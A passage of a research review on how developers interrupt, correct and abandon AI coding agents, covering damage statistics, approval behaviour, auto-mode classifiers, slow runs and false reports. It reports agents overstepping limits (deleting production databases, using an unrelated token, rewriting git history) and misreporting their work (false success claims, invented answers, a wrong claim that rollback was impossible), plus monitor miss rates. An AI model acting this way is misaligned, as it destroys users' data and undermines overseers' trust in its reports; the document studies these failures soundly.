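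### How much damage agents cause

Tang and colleagues used their LLM judge to rate the damage in each misalignment episode. In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. In another 8.44%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. The damage was hard to reverse in 11 of the 16,118 episodes (0.07%). For most of the remaining 1%, the log did not show the outcome.

Some of the easily reversed damage was very minor, such as the reformatted slides and the failing year test described earlier. The published shares imply that about half of all damaging episodes involved faulty code, such as a change that broke the build. The damage affected only the code or the task at hand in about three-quarters of damaging episodes, and reached the wider project in 19%, for example when an agent put the wrong page on a live website or committed work to the wrong branch.

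Based on the percentages in the paper, five of the 11 serious episodes damaged external systems, four damaged the project, one damaged the code and one damaged the software environment. About six came from command-line sessions and five from code editors. In most of them, the agent broke an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do. One agent finalised a release without confirmation, another rewrote the project's git history and deleted uncommitted work, and a third downgraded core packages in an environment for training models.

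Tang and colleagues describe one of the 11 in more detail. A developer wanted passwordless login for an application whose user accounts were in Amazon Cognito. The agent edited the configuration for Terraform, a tool that creates, changes and deletes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. The edits led Terraform to replace the pool of accounts with a new one, and the developer reported that this had destroyed user data. An error message later showed that the agent's next changes would have deleted the pool again. The developer reverted the code, repaired the damage by hand and told the agent to stop making changes and only plan a safe recovery.

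The judge counted this as a constraint violation because the agent should have inferred the rule once the developer had lost data. The developer also prevented a second deletion without interrupting anything, because the error came before the damage.

The conclusion that such damage is rare is more reliable than the exact count of 11, because the judge was least accurate on severity. When the researchers reran the analysis with a second model, hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes, but 2% is nearly 30 times the original 0.07%. Tang and colleagues also warn that their data underrepresent private projects and internal company work. An agent is probably more likely to encounter a valuable production database there.

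Anthropic's data on individual actions support the same conclusion. In a sample of almost a million tool calls from its public API, nearly half of them for software engineering, Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. But if each action in a 20-step turn had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 15% of such turns would contain at least one irreversible action. Users presumably wanted most of these actions, including the email, so interruptions over dangerous commands can still be rare.

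### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, which also hosts the applications its agent builds. Lemkin had put the project under a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to the live system. He had also told the agent not to proceed without human approval. According to Fortune (2025), the agent ran unauthorised commands that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

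Lemkin discovered the loss on the ninth day of the experiment, Tom's Hardware reported. When he questioned the agent, it told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY reproduces a post in which Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked after all. He could have lost the data for good if he had believed the agent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. The freeze had evidently not removed the agent's access to the live database. Replit then began automatically separating development and production databases.

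*How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes an incident in early 2026 that began with a setup mistake rather than a broken rule. Its author, Alexey Grigorev, runs DataTalks.Club, a platform for data courses, and was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud. According to Fortune (2026), an error in setting up a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which infrastructure was real and which was safe to delete. Instead of removing duplicates, it erased the production system, including a database with years of course records.

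Terraform can show a plan of its changes before applying them. A commenter in dsr12's online discussion of the post (2026) quoted Grigorev's admission that he let Claude Code run both steps "instead of going through the plan manually". The agent later ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes the infrastructure Terraform manages. Grigorev knew the tool well enough to teach it, so the mistake was not due to inexperience.

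Accounts differ slightly on when Grigorev noticed the damage. Fortune writes that he realised the system had begun to destroy the live environment. In Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he asks the agent where the database is and learns that it is gone. Either way, he was too late to save it by stopping the agent. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data within about a day.

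The third deletion took nine seconds, according to Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates it to 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane writes that Cursor's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When its credentials did not work, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

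Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so the deletion was at least scope overreach. The agent later quoted a rule against destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user requests them. A call to a cloud provider is not a git command, so the deletion did not break the rule's exact wording, but it clearly went against the rule's purpose.

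Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old, and Crane spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway eventually recovered the database, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware.

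In the Replit and PocketOS cases, the agent also wrote a confession when the developer asked what had happened. Replit's agent attributed the deletion to panic over empty query results. These confessions are weak evidence of why the agents acted, because a model can generate a plausible explanation without an accurate record of the cause. Replit's agent was also wrong about whether the rollback would work, which was much easier to check.

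### Why interruption came too late

To stop the PocketOS deletion, a developer would have had to read the command, recognise the danger and press a key within nine seconds. Even that might not have been enough, because interrupting an agent can cancel a tool call on the developer's machine but can't recall a request that a remote server has already accepted. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's interface carried out such deletions immediately and offered no way to undo them.

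Railway's dashboard let users reverse the same kind of deletion for 48 hours, and the company has since applied the same 48-hour period to deletions requested by programs. This makes it much less important to react within seconds. Had the change been in place, Crane could have undone the deletion himself, even though he noticed it ten minutes later.

The three incidents are good evidence that a deletion can finish before the developer stops it, but not of how often this happens. They became news because nobody stopped the deletions in time. A developer who pressed Esc in time would have much less to report, and the log might contain only an interruption followed by a correction.

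Some dangerous operations leave more time to react. At Anthropic, an agent in a long session tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Anthropic says an automated check flagged the commands before they ran. Unlike in the PocketOS case, a person watching that queue might have had time to object.

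### How closely developers read prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The rejection rate for plans is close to the rough estimate of one in three in the earlier discussion of *SWE-chat*, which makes it more likely that many interruptions at plan approval are plan rejections.

Most agent actions are harmless, so even a developer who read every prompt carefully would approve nearly all of them. A 97% approval rate therefore does not by itself show that developers are careless. To measure attention, Anthropic needed to know how developers respond to dangerous commands.

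Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it caused no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

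The result suggests that confirmation prompts catch far fewer dangerous commands than one might hope, and fewer still in long sessions. But the testers had none of their own data at risk in the test environment, and developers might read more carefully when a command names their own production database. Anthropic also published the study to justify making auto mode, its automated alternative, the default. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agreed in August 2026 that constant confirmation does not produce safe behaviour, but wanted more independent evidence of how well auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

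The survey by Wu and colleagues provides some independent evidence that people do not always pay close attention to what they approve. Of its respondents, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or external services. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

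A developer can be careful about code and careless about commands because the two checks are different. The developer can return to a code change after the agent has finished, but a permission prompt arrives in the middle of other work and requires the developer to predict what a command will do. A command can also delete data without leaving a trace in the code. Still, developers who inspected changes line by line or file by file were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to sensitive data without close review, so some reviewing habits may carry over from code to commands.

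The 64% does not mean that most developers approve everything. If answers about the seven action types were independent, and each type had only the lowest observed share of 21%, then

$$1-(1-0.21)^7 \approx 0.81$$

or 81% of respondents would have reported the habit for at least one type. The observed figure is lower, so the habit must be concentrated in a smaller group of people who approve several types of action without looking closely. Approving a familiar, low-risk action quickly can also be reasonable, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

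Among surveyed developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. These developers may rely on watching the agent and stopping it when necessary, but the survey did not test this. That strategy works poorly for commands that finish quickly, such as the nine-second deletion.

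Many developers do not see permission prompts. In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses them. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. Prompts therefore cannot explain why these developers so rarely interrupt dangerous commands.

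### Automated approval

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier replaces most permission prompts. The agent can read files and make edits inside the project without this check, because developers can review such edits later. The classifier checks shell commands and other actions that could do more harm. Its fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach.

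The classifier has to judge both what an action will do and whether the user authorised it. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic distinguishes this overeager behaviour from honest mistakes, in which an agent misjudges what a command will affect. The PocketOS agent appears to have done both. It used a token it had no permission to use for this purpose, and by its own account it guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

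In the study of paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while the testers refused 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed, so using both checks would have caught 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than auto mode alone.

If these rates applied to real work, replacing human review with auto mode would reduce $1-b$ from 0.864 to 0.11. Developers would interrupt agents over dangerous commands about 87% less often, even if agents attempted as many of these commands and developers reacted as quickly as before.

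The classifier did somewhat worse in an earlier test on 52 real overeager actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, letting 17% of them through. With so few examples, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as having the user's consent. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history.

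The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, but false alarms add up over a session. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a blocked action, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But that figure could occur whether the classifier stops many dangerous commands or hardly any.

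Evidence from real use is more favourable to auto mode, though indirect. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so serious harm is much rarer in ordinary use. Developers chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems.

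Anthropic still recommends that developers review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Developers are more likely to catch a harmful action if they have not already approved 50 routine commands that day.

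## Slow, stuck and costly runs

Developers also stop agents simply because the work is taking too long. Anthropic attributes 17% of interruptions to Claude being "slow, hanging, or excessive". Since users interrupt 5 to 9% of turns, this happens in roughly one turn in a hundred. The category includes slow generation by the model, commands that take a long time to run, repeated attempts that keep failing, and work the task doesn't need. Anthropic has not published a breakdown. Repeated failures and needless work can reflect poor judgment, while slow generation usually doesn't, but the developer may see the same nearly motionless screen in every case.

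### How long turns last

| Data | Median turn | 90th percentile | Longest turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic | about 45 seconds | — | 1 in 1,000 over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
| Claude Code, *SWE-chat* | about 20 seconds | under 1.5 minutes | 1 in 1,000 over 55 minutes |
| GitHub Copilot, Liu and colleagues | 63 seconds | 6.5 minutes | — |
| Claude Code and Codex, *TraceLab* | 38 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 1 in 100 over 44 minutes |

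Most turns end before a developer has much reason to be impatient. In Anthropic's data, the median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds from autumn 2025 to early January 2026, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users had doubled and people had gone back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

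Very long turns are about ten times as common in the University of Washington's *TraceLab*. Its sessions come from research on computer systems, so the agents probably run many long experiments. All these figures understate how long the work would have taken, because a turn is recorded as ending when the developer presses Esc.

A small share of turns accounts for most of the waiting. In the Copilot data, the average turn lasts 396 seconds, slightly longer than the 90th percentile. Based on this average and the published percentiles, the longest tenth of turns makes up at least two-thirds of the total time. Developers may therefore think an agent is slow because of a few turns a day.

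### Where the time goes

The two sets of production traces appear to disagree about what developers are waiting for. In a typical Copilot session with several turns, Liu and colleagues found that the model's work took 13.7% of the elapsed time and tools took 2.0%, with nearly all the rest passing between turns. In *TraceLab*, by contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that tools took 59.8% of the time agents spent responding and the model took 41.0%. (The two overlap slightly.)

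The disagreement mostly comes from comparing medians with totals. The median turn in *TraceLab* has 28.8 seconds of generation and 0.3 seconds of tool use, but the average turn has 1.7 minutes of generation and 2.5 minutes of tool use. Copilot shows a similar pattern. Its average turn has 7.6 tool calls averaging 16.7 seconds each, for a total of about two minutes, or a third of the average turn. So a developer is probably waiting for the model after half a minute, but is more likely to be waiting for a command after half an hour.

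About 4% of tool calls in *TraceLab* last more than a minute, but they take up 85% of tool time. Multiplying that 85% by the tools' share of response time suggests that these calls account for about half the time developers wait for a response.

Some of this time is spent waiting for the developer. Claude Code's question tool keeps running until somebody answers, so an unanswered question counts as a slow tool. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues could separate the time a command spent running from the time around it. The time around it made up 18.6% of the total. It was usually a fraction of a second but reached ten seconds or more in 1% of calls, and they suspect that approvals explain many of the longer delays. An agent that seems to have hung may be waiting for the developer to answer a prompt they haven't noticed.

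### Slow generation

The model usually takes a few seconds to choose its next step. The median model call in Copilot takes 5.3 seconds, but in *TraceLab*, one in ten stretches of generation lasts more than 22 seconds. The model also generates text more slowly when it has more to read. Codex's typical output speed fell from about 43 tokens (short pieces of text) per second early in a session to about 29 when the context reached 185,000 tokens.

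Summarising a long conversation adds another pause. It happens in 7.8% of Copilot sessions and typically takes 22% of the turn's time. In *TraceLab*, 86.5% of these summaries came in the middle of the agent's work rather than after a new message, so nothing the developer had done would explain the pause.

Long reasoning can look even more like a crash. In February 2026, Claude Code ran Opus 4.6 with its "effort" setting, which controls how much the model reasons, at high by default. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the interface appeared frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which had been much faster and only slightly less capable in its tests. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

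Many users evidently preferred to wait longer for better work. A developer who presses Esc during a long silence may interrupt the agent's reasoning when it would have improved the result, and has no way of knowing this.

### Long-running commands

Reading a file takes Copilot's agent a few tens of milliseconds. Builds and terminal commands are much less predictable. Half finish within a few seconds, but builds average 78 seconds and terminal commands 68, and the slowest 1% take several minutes.

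Terminal commands that fail tend to take longer than those that succeed, and at the 95th percentile they run 48 times as long. The longer a command has been running, the more likely it is to fail, so developers can have good reason to be impatient. Those who know the project have even better evidence. One participant in Kumar and colleagues' study, for example, guessed from an unusually long test run that the tests were failing.

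A command can fail without the agent having made a mistake, though, since a failing test suite may have found the bug the agent was looking for. The agent's choice of command is a better guide to its judgment. If it runs an hour of tests to check a change that one test covers, it has wasted time even if every test passes. The traces can't show how often this happens, because both research teams left out the text of the commands.

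Codex can also appear to be stuck in a loop when it is only waiting for a command to finish. It checks on the running command with a tool called `write_stdin`, sometimes many times in a row, so a developer may see the same line repeat while a build is running normally. In *TraceLab*, `write_stdin` accounts for 21.7% of Codex's tool calls and 89% of the measured time its tools spent running.

### Repeated failures and needless work

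Liu and colleagues grouped Copilot turns by activity pattern and found that 9.1% consisted of long sequences of failures and retries. The median turn in this group had 36 model calls. At 5.3 seconds each, these calls would take more than three minutes, not including the time spent running commands.

Some of these turns are useful. In the example that Liu and colleagues describe, the agent runs a command that fails, looks up the errors, edits a file, builds the project and tries again, as a human programmer might. In a loop, however, the agent gets no new information between attempts, as when it rereads a file that hasn't changed.

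The harness can also make an agent go in circles. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. Claude could see its edits but not why it had made them, and users reported that it had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. Developers who stopped Claude for repeating itself during those two weeks may have been reacting to a fault in the product rather than to poor judgment by the model.

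"Excessive" could also refer to needless work, such as extra edits, or to long explanations. Cutting what looks unnecessary can also do harm. In April, Anthropic told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final responses. One of its evaluations later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction after four days.

### Nudging an agent back on course

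*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to correct agents before a developer has to. The researchers work at Meta, where thousands of developers use an internal coding agent in VS Code. They first sorted the problems in runs that developers had marked "Dislike" into categories. They then used a language model to look for the same problems in 42,807 runs from five weeks of ordinary use.

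| Problem | What the agent does | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | Ignores a constraint, a detail or feedback | 15.95% |
| Tool call failure | Repeats invalid calls or ignores their errors | 14.02% |
| Unrequested changes | Edits things the user didn't ask it to edit | 6.62% |
| Infinite loop | Repeats actions or reasoning with little progress | 5.21% |
| Any of these | | 29.2% |

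Nanda and colleagues required at least 80% of the classifier's detections to be correct, so up to a fifth of the flagged runs may have been fine. They don't report how many problems it missed.

Agents using Claude Opus 4.5, the newer and stronger model, failed to follow instructions less often than those using Sonnet 4.5 (13.19% of runs compared with 18.69%), but they got stuck in loops more often (3.59% compared with 2.18%). Developers may have given Opus harder tasks, since the models were not assigned at random.

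Wink runs a second model alongside the agent. At fixed intervals (every five steps in one experiment), this observer checks the record of the run so far for the problems in the table. If it finds one, it writes a short correction, which the harness inserts into the agent's context after its next action. The agent doesn't pause for the check, and the developer doesn't see the message. In one case, an agent kept rereading an unchanged file, and the correction pointed it to the copy already in its context. In another, a developer had asked for a particular code-review tool, but the agent was gathering the changes by hand. It ran the tool after the correction.

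Of the runs corrected once, 90.93% recovered, including 94.29% of those with loops. When the observer had to step in more than once, the recovery rate for loops was 73.78%. An LLM judge counted an agent as recovered if it stopped the behaviour and made progress over the next 15 steps, so a recovered agent did not necessarily finish the task.

These rates also include agents that would have recovered without help, so a separate experiment gives a better idea of Wink's effect. In some runs, the observer could detect problems but not send corrections. It found problems in 18.61% of its checks of those runs, compared with 15.14% when it could intervene. By that measure, Wink reduced misbehaviour by about a fifth, much less than the 90% recovery rate might suggest.

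In a sample of failed corrections that the researchers examined, the agent had ignored the advice in 37%. In 22%, it escaped the loop but ended the task too early, leaving the work unfinished. In 19%, the editor or a tool had broken, which advice can't repair. Another 11% involved difficult merge conflicts, where two sets of changes to the same code don't fit together.

Meta then tested Wink for 15 days on half of its live traffic. Engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session, but the $p$-value of 0.014 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 8%, so the true reduction may be quite small. Agents used 5.3% fewer tokens. Running time fell by 4.3%, which was not statistically significant ($p = 0.073$). Nanda and colleagues don't break down the interventions by reason. Some corrections also made the agent stop and ask the developer a question, which may have added to the developer's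 work.

Even so, this evidence is unusually direct, because the developers' sessions differed only in whether Wink could correct the agent. Some interventions result from agent behaviour that a brief reminder can change, but most interventions still occurred with Wink switched on.

### What a long run costs

The average turn in *TraceLab* would cost $1.01 at the providers' list prices, and the median turn $0.33. One session in a hundred would cost more than $178. The model processes the whole conversation again at each step, which accounts for 59.5% of the cost, compared with 11.2% for the model's output.

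Loops are therefore expensive even when the agent writes almost nothing. The Copilot turns with repeated failures had a median of 36 model calls, each with more than 80,000 tokens of context. At the price Zhu and colleagues list for Claude Opus to reread stored context ($0.50 per million tokens), the total is

$$36 \times 0.08 \times \$0.50 = \$1.44$$

or more than four times the cost of the median turn in *TraceLab*. Without stored context, the price is ten times as high.

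Pausing to think can also make the next message more expensive. Copilot's servers keep nearly all of the processed context for two minutes after a turn. After ten minutes, they have usually discarded almost all of it, so the model must process the conversation again. With 120,000 tokens of context, that would raise the price of processing it from about 6 cents to 60. Few developers would let a bad run continue to save 54 cents, but the tokens may matter more than the money to developers whose plans have a usage limit.

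In *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues found that vibe coding, which leaves nearly all the code to the agent, had a median cost of $2.71 per 100 committed lines, compared with $0.92 when developer and agent wrote the code together. But the $0.92 figure also counts lines that the developer typed, which add nothing to the agent's bill, so shared work would look cheaper even if the agent were equally wasteful in both cases. The difference therefore doesn't show that closer supervision cuts waste.

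In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 39% of developers often hit a usage limit before finishing a task, and only 9% said cost and limits did not affect how they used agents. A limit can end a run without the developer deciding to stop it, so interruption rates don't include these stops. Developers can also reach a limit for reasons unrelated to the task. Anthropic believes its March bug used up some customers' allowances faster because deleting the reasoning also made the stored context unusable.

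Among developers who had intervened because a run took too much time or money, 63% wanted the agent to check in when use exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the others. This association was stronger than the one between intervening over a misunderstood task and wanting the agent to ask about ambiguous instructions. The request to check in is hard to meet unless the developer states a budget, because nothing else reliably indicates that a 20-minute run is longer than expected.

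Wu and colleagues found no significant association between stepping in over repeated unsuccessful actions and any of the check-ins they listed. The group may have been too small to show one, or a developer who sees an agent fail five times in a row may want it to change its approach rather than ask a question.

### Latency or poor judgment

An agent that fails repeatedly should become less confident in its approach. Suppose there is a chance $d$ that the approach cannot work at all, and that otherwise each new attempt has a chance $s$ of succeeding. After $n$ failures, the chance that the agent has reached a dead end is

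$$\frac{d}{d+(1-d)(1-s)^n}$$

With $d = 0.2$ and $s = 0.4$, this rises from 20% at the start to 54% after three failures and 76% after five. These numbers are invented, but they show why it may be sensible to try a second time but not a sixth. The calculation assumes that the agent changes something each time. If it repeats the same action under the same conditions, even the second attempt is probably a waste.

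By this standard, the best evidence of poor judgment is what the agent did between failures, not how long it took. Meta's results suggest that agents often already have the information they need to escape a loop, since the observer based its advice on the same record of the run. That counts against the agent's judgment in those cases, but not in the case of Anthropic's bug, where the harness had removed the earlier reasoning that showed what Claude had already considered.

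Interruptions caused by slow generation are the weakest evidence about an agent's judgment, because developers would interrupt the same agent less often on faster servers, even if it made the same decisions. Interruptions during long commands fall somewhere in between, because the agent chooses the command but not the speed of the project's tests.

Developers probably interrupt only a minority of the retry loops they could. They stop roughly 0.9 to 1.5% of Claude Code turns for slowness, while 9.1% of Copilot turns contain long sequences of retries. The products differ, and some of those retries succeed. But if Claude Code had such sequences as often as Copilot, stops for slowness would end at most one in six of them, even if every such stop ended one. In the other cases, the developer may have been doing something else, or may have been watching and thought the next attempt would work.

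## False reports of success, takeover and abandoned work

Interrupting an agent can only catch problems that appear while it is working. Many appear later, when the agent has reported that it is finished and the developer tries the result. Tang and colleagues found faulty code in 17.82% of misalignment episodes and false reports by the agent about its own work in 22.58%.

### Faulty code and false reports

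Faulty code means the agent attempted the right task but got it wrong, as in the earlier example of a new test that expected the wrong year. A quarter of faulty-code episodes did some damage, such as a broken build or a crash, compared with about 8.5% of all episodes.

Falsely reporting success is a separate failure from writing faulty code. An agent can admit that its code doesn't work, or it can claim to have done something it never did. In one session, a developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that it had checked everything and all ten items were complete. When the developer tried to add an extra IP address, the program failed because the database had no column for it. The developer had asked only for verification, so the false report defeated the purpose of the request.

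The two problems appear in the same session about 1.2 times as often as chance would predict. In 27.56% of false reports, the agent had also violated a constraint, for example by reporting that it had met a condition set by the developer when part of the work was missing.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers often saw agents claim to have completed work that was missing or broken, and 39% often received output that was plausible but incorrect. About half (51%) found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

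False reports made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but episodes of all kinds became rarer per turn, so the growing share doesn't mean that agents became less honest. The growth was not statistically significant within editors or within command-line tools. Part of it probably comes from the increasing number of command-line sessions, where false reports are a larger share of complaints. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and finished-sounding answers more than accurate reporting, which is harder to measure.

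### Mistakes and overselling

An agent can produce a false report by misreading a test result or by inventing one. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applies a stricter test to 8,600 sessions from *SWE-chat* and Transluce's own work. An agent *oversells* its work if a reasonable user would believe the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the transcript supports, and if an accurate report would have been easy to give. An LLM judge compares each claim with what the agent's tools returned.

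In a mild case, an agent deployed a navigation link that had been missing and requested the page to check it, but the server redirected the request to a sign-in screen. The agent never saw the link but listed it under "Verified working". The developer could check the link by looking at the page.

In a severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the developer about a design, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up a choice for each question and committed them to a file that other agents would treat as final. The developer, who had never seen any of the questions, then asked where the answers had come from.

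Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of *SWE-chat* sessions. Tang and colleagues report a much larger figure, but the two are compatible because theirs is a share of episodes and includes minor cases and honest mistakes. Their data contain about 3,640 false reports in 20,574 sessions, so at most 18% of sessions had one. Tang and colleagues count only false reports that drew a complaint, whereas Transluce's judge can also flag those the developer believed.

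The rate of overselling probably depends on the work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes its author's frequent use of agents on tasks that are very difficult or hard to check, and says this use probably makes overselling both more common and more visible. A developer asking for a small change with a good test suite may see far less of it.

### How episodes end

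Only 9.33% of the episodes in Tang and colleagues' data have a visible resolution.

| Who resolved the problem | Share of resolved episodes | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, after pushback | 91.49% | 1,376 |
| The developer, by taking over | 5.52% | 83 |
| The agent, unprompted | 2.99% | 45 |

For the other 90.67%, the log does not show whether anyone fixed the problem. Some of these problems may have remained, but others may have been fixed without a record, because developers are more likely to report that something is broken than to confirm that it now works. Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions suggests that most trouble is recoverable. Among sessions with clear evidence of trouble, such as a failed test or a frustrated user, 80 to 81% still achieved at least part of the user's goal when the user had intermediate or better knowledge of the task, compared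 with 60% for novices. Partial success is a lenient standard, though, and a session can succeed with some problems unsolved.

Some problems take only one message to resolve. An agent deploying an application joined two commands with `&&`, which the developer's version of PowerShell did not accept. The developer passed on the error, and the agent ran the commands separately.

Tang and colleagues interpret the 91.49% as evidence that developers are the ones keeping agents on course. That is true of the recorded episodes, but a high figure is almost inevitable because every episode requires an objection from the developer. If an agent wrote a bug, ran the tests and fixed the bug before reporting back, the developer had nothing to object to, so the study recorded no episode. The 2.99% is therefore weak evidence of how often agents correct their own mistakes.

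It matters whether the agent gets feedback from something other than the developer. Agents corrected their own malformed commands and tool calls in 20.21% of cases, probably because the shell returns an error immediately. A missing database column causes no error until somebody uses the feature. The 20.21% must be a share of resolved cases, because 20.21% of all episodes with malformed commands or tool calls would be about 93, twice the number of unprompted corrections in the whole dataset.

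### Takeovers and the undo button

Scope overreach has the highest takeover rate of any symptom, at 13.33% of resolved episodes. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers find it easier to undo the extra work than to tell the agent what to remove. A developer who wanted an explanation and got an edit can undo it and lose almost nothing. Undoing faulty code removes the feature along with the bug, so the developer still needs someone to write the feature.

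This explanation is plausible but rests on few cases. If overreach episodes had a visible resolution as often as the rest, the 13.33% would be about 20 takeovers. Takeovers were also more common in code editors (7.31% of resolved episodes) than on the command line (3.02%). This fits the explanation, since a developer in an editor already has the changed file open.

All these figures are probably too low, because Tang and colleagues could count a takeover only when the developer mentioned it in a message.

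### Degrees of abandonment

Developers can give up on part of an agent's work or all of it, before or after the agent finishes.

| Degree | What the developer or project gives up | What may survive | Where it leaves evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded code | Some of the agent's lines | The rest of the change | The difference between the agent's edits and the commit |
| Restarted session | The conversation | The task and the edited files | A second session on the same task |
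| Run given up | The agent's attempt at the task | Anything the developer learned from it | Often nowhere |
| Unmerged pull request | A change submitted to a project | The same fix in another form | The project's public history |

**Discarded code.** Baumann and colleagues replayed every edit in a session in order, marked each line the agent introduced and checked which lines were in the final commit. They calculated two rates:

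$$\text{coding efficiency} = \frac{\text{agent lines in the commit}}{\text{all lines the agent wrote}} \qquad \text{code survival rate} = \frac{\text{agent lines in the commit}}{\text{agent lines left when it finished}}$$

The first is 59.4% and the second 65.4%. The difference is code that the agent replaced itself, often because the developer had pushed back.

Of every 100 lines the agent wrote, developers committed about 59, left out 30 and directly rewrote about three, while the agent rewrote eight. By this measure, developers drop an agent's code about ten times as often as they repair it. Some dropped code could return in another form, for example if a developer moves the idea to a different file. The researchers checked 100 deletions and found that 92 did not reappear in any form. Even if the other 8% counted as fully reused, efficiency would rise by only about two percentage points.

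The true figure may well be lower than 59.4%, because the calculation leaves out the quarter of sessions in which people wrote all the committed code. If an agent wrote code in those sessions, the developers discarded all of it. The first release of *SWE-chat* gave 44.3%, but the mix of projects and agents changed so much between releases that the increase is weak evidence that agents improved.

A high survival rate doesn't prove that the code is good. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in vibe-coding sessions, compared with 55.9% when developer and agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues say this could reflect better code or less careful checking. An automated security scan supports the second explanation, as vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for shared work. However, a single rule about GitHub's automation files accounted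 for a third of the detected vulnerabilities, and the types of project may differ between the two groups.

Wu and colleagues found that 37% of developers often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. A restart gives up the conversation but not necessarily the task. It can help because the model otherwise rereads the old conversation at each step, including failed attempts, outdated instructions and perhaps a false claim that the work is complete. However, the developer has to explain the task again. Another 25% of respondents had lost progress after unexpected context resets, which also force the developer to repeat the explanation.

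A developer who restarts because of bad code may also need to restore the files, since a new session does not remove bugs from them. Tang and colleagues found that after a session with a misalignment episode, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Faulty code was especially likely to recur. The later sessions were not necessarily restarts, and some of the difference may be because some projects are harder than others.

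Researchers define abandoned runs in different ways. Anthropic counts a troubled session as abandoned if a classifier judges that it failed and it produced no code. This happened in 19% of novices' troubled sessions and 5 to 7% of everyone else's. The definition misses sessions where the developer later deletes all the agent's code, because Anthropic cannot observe what happens to code after the session.

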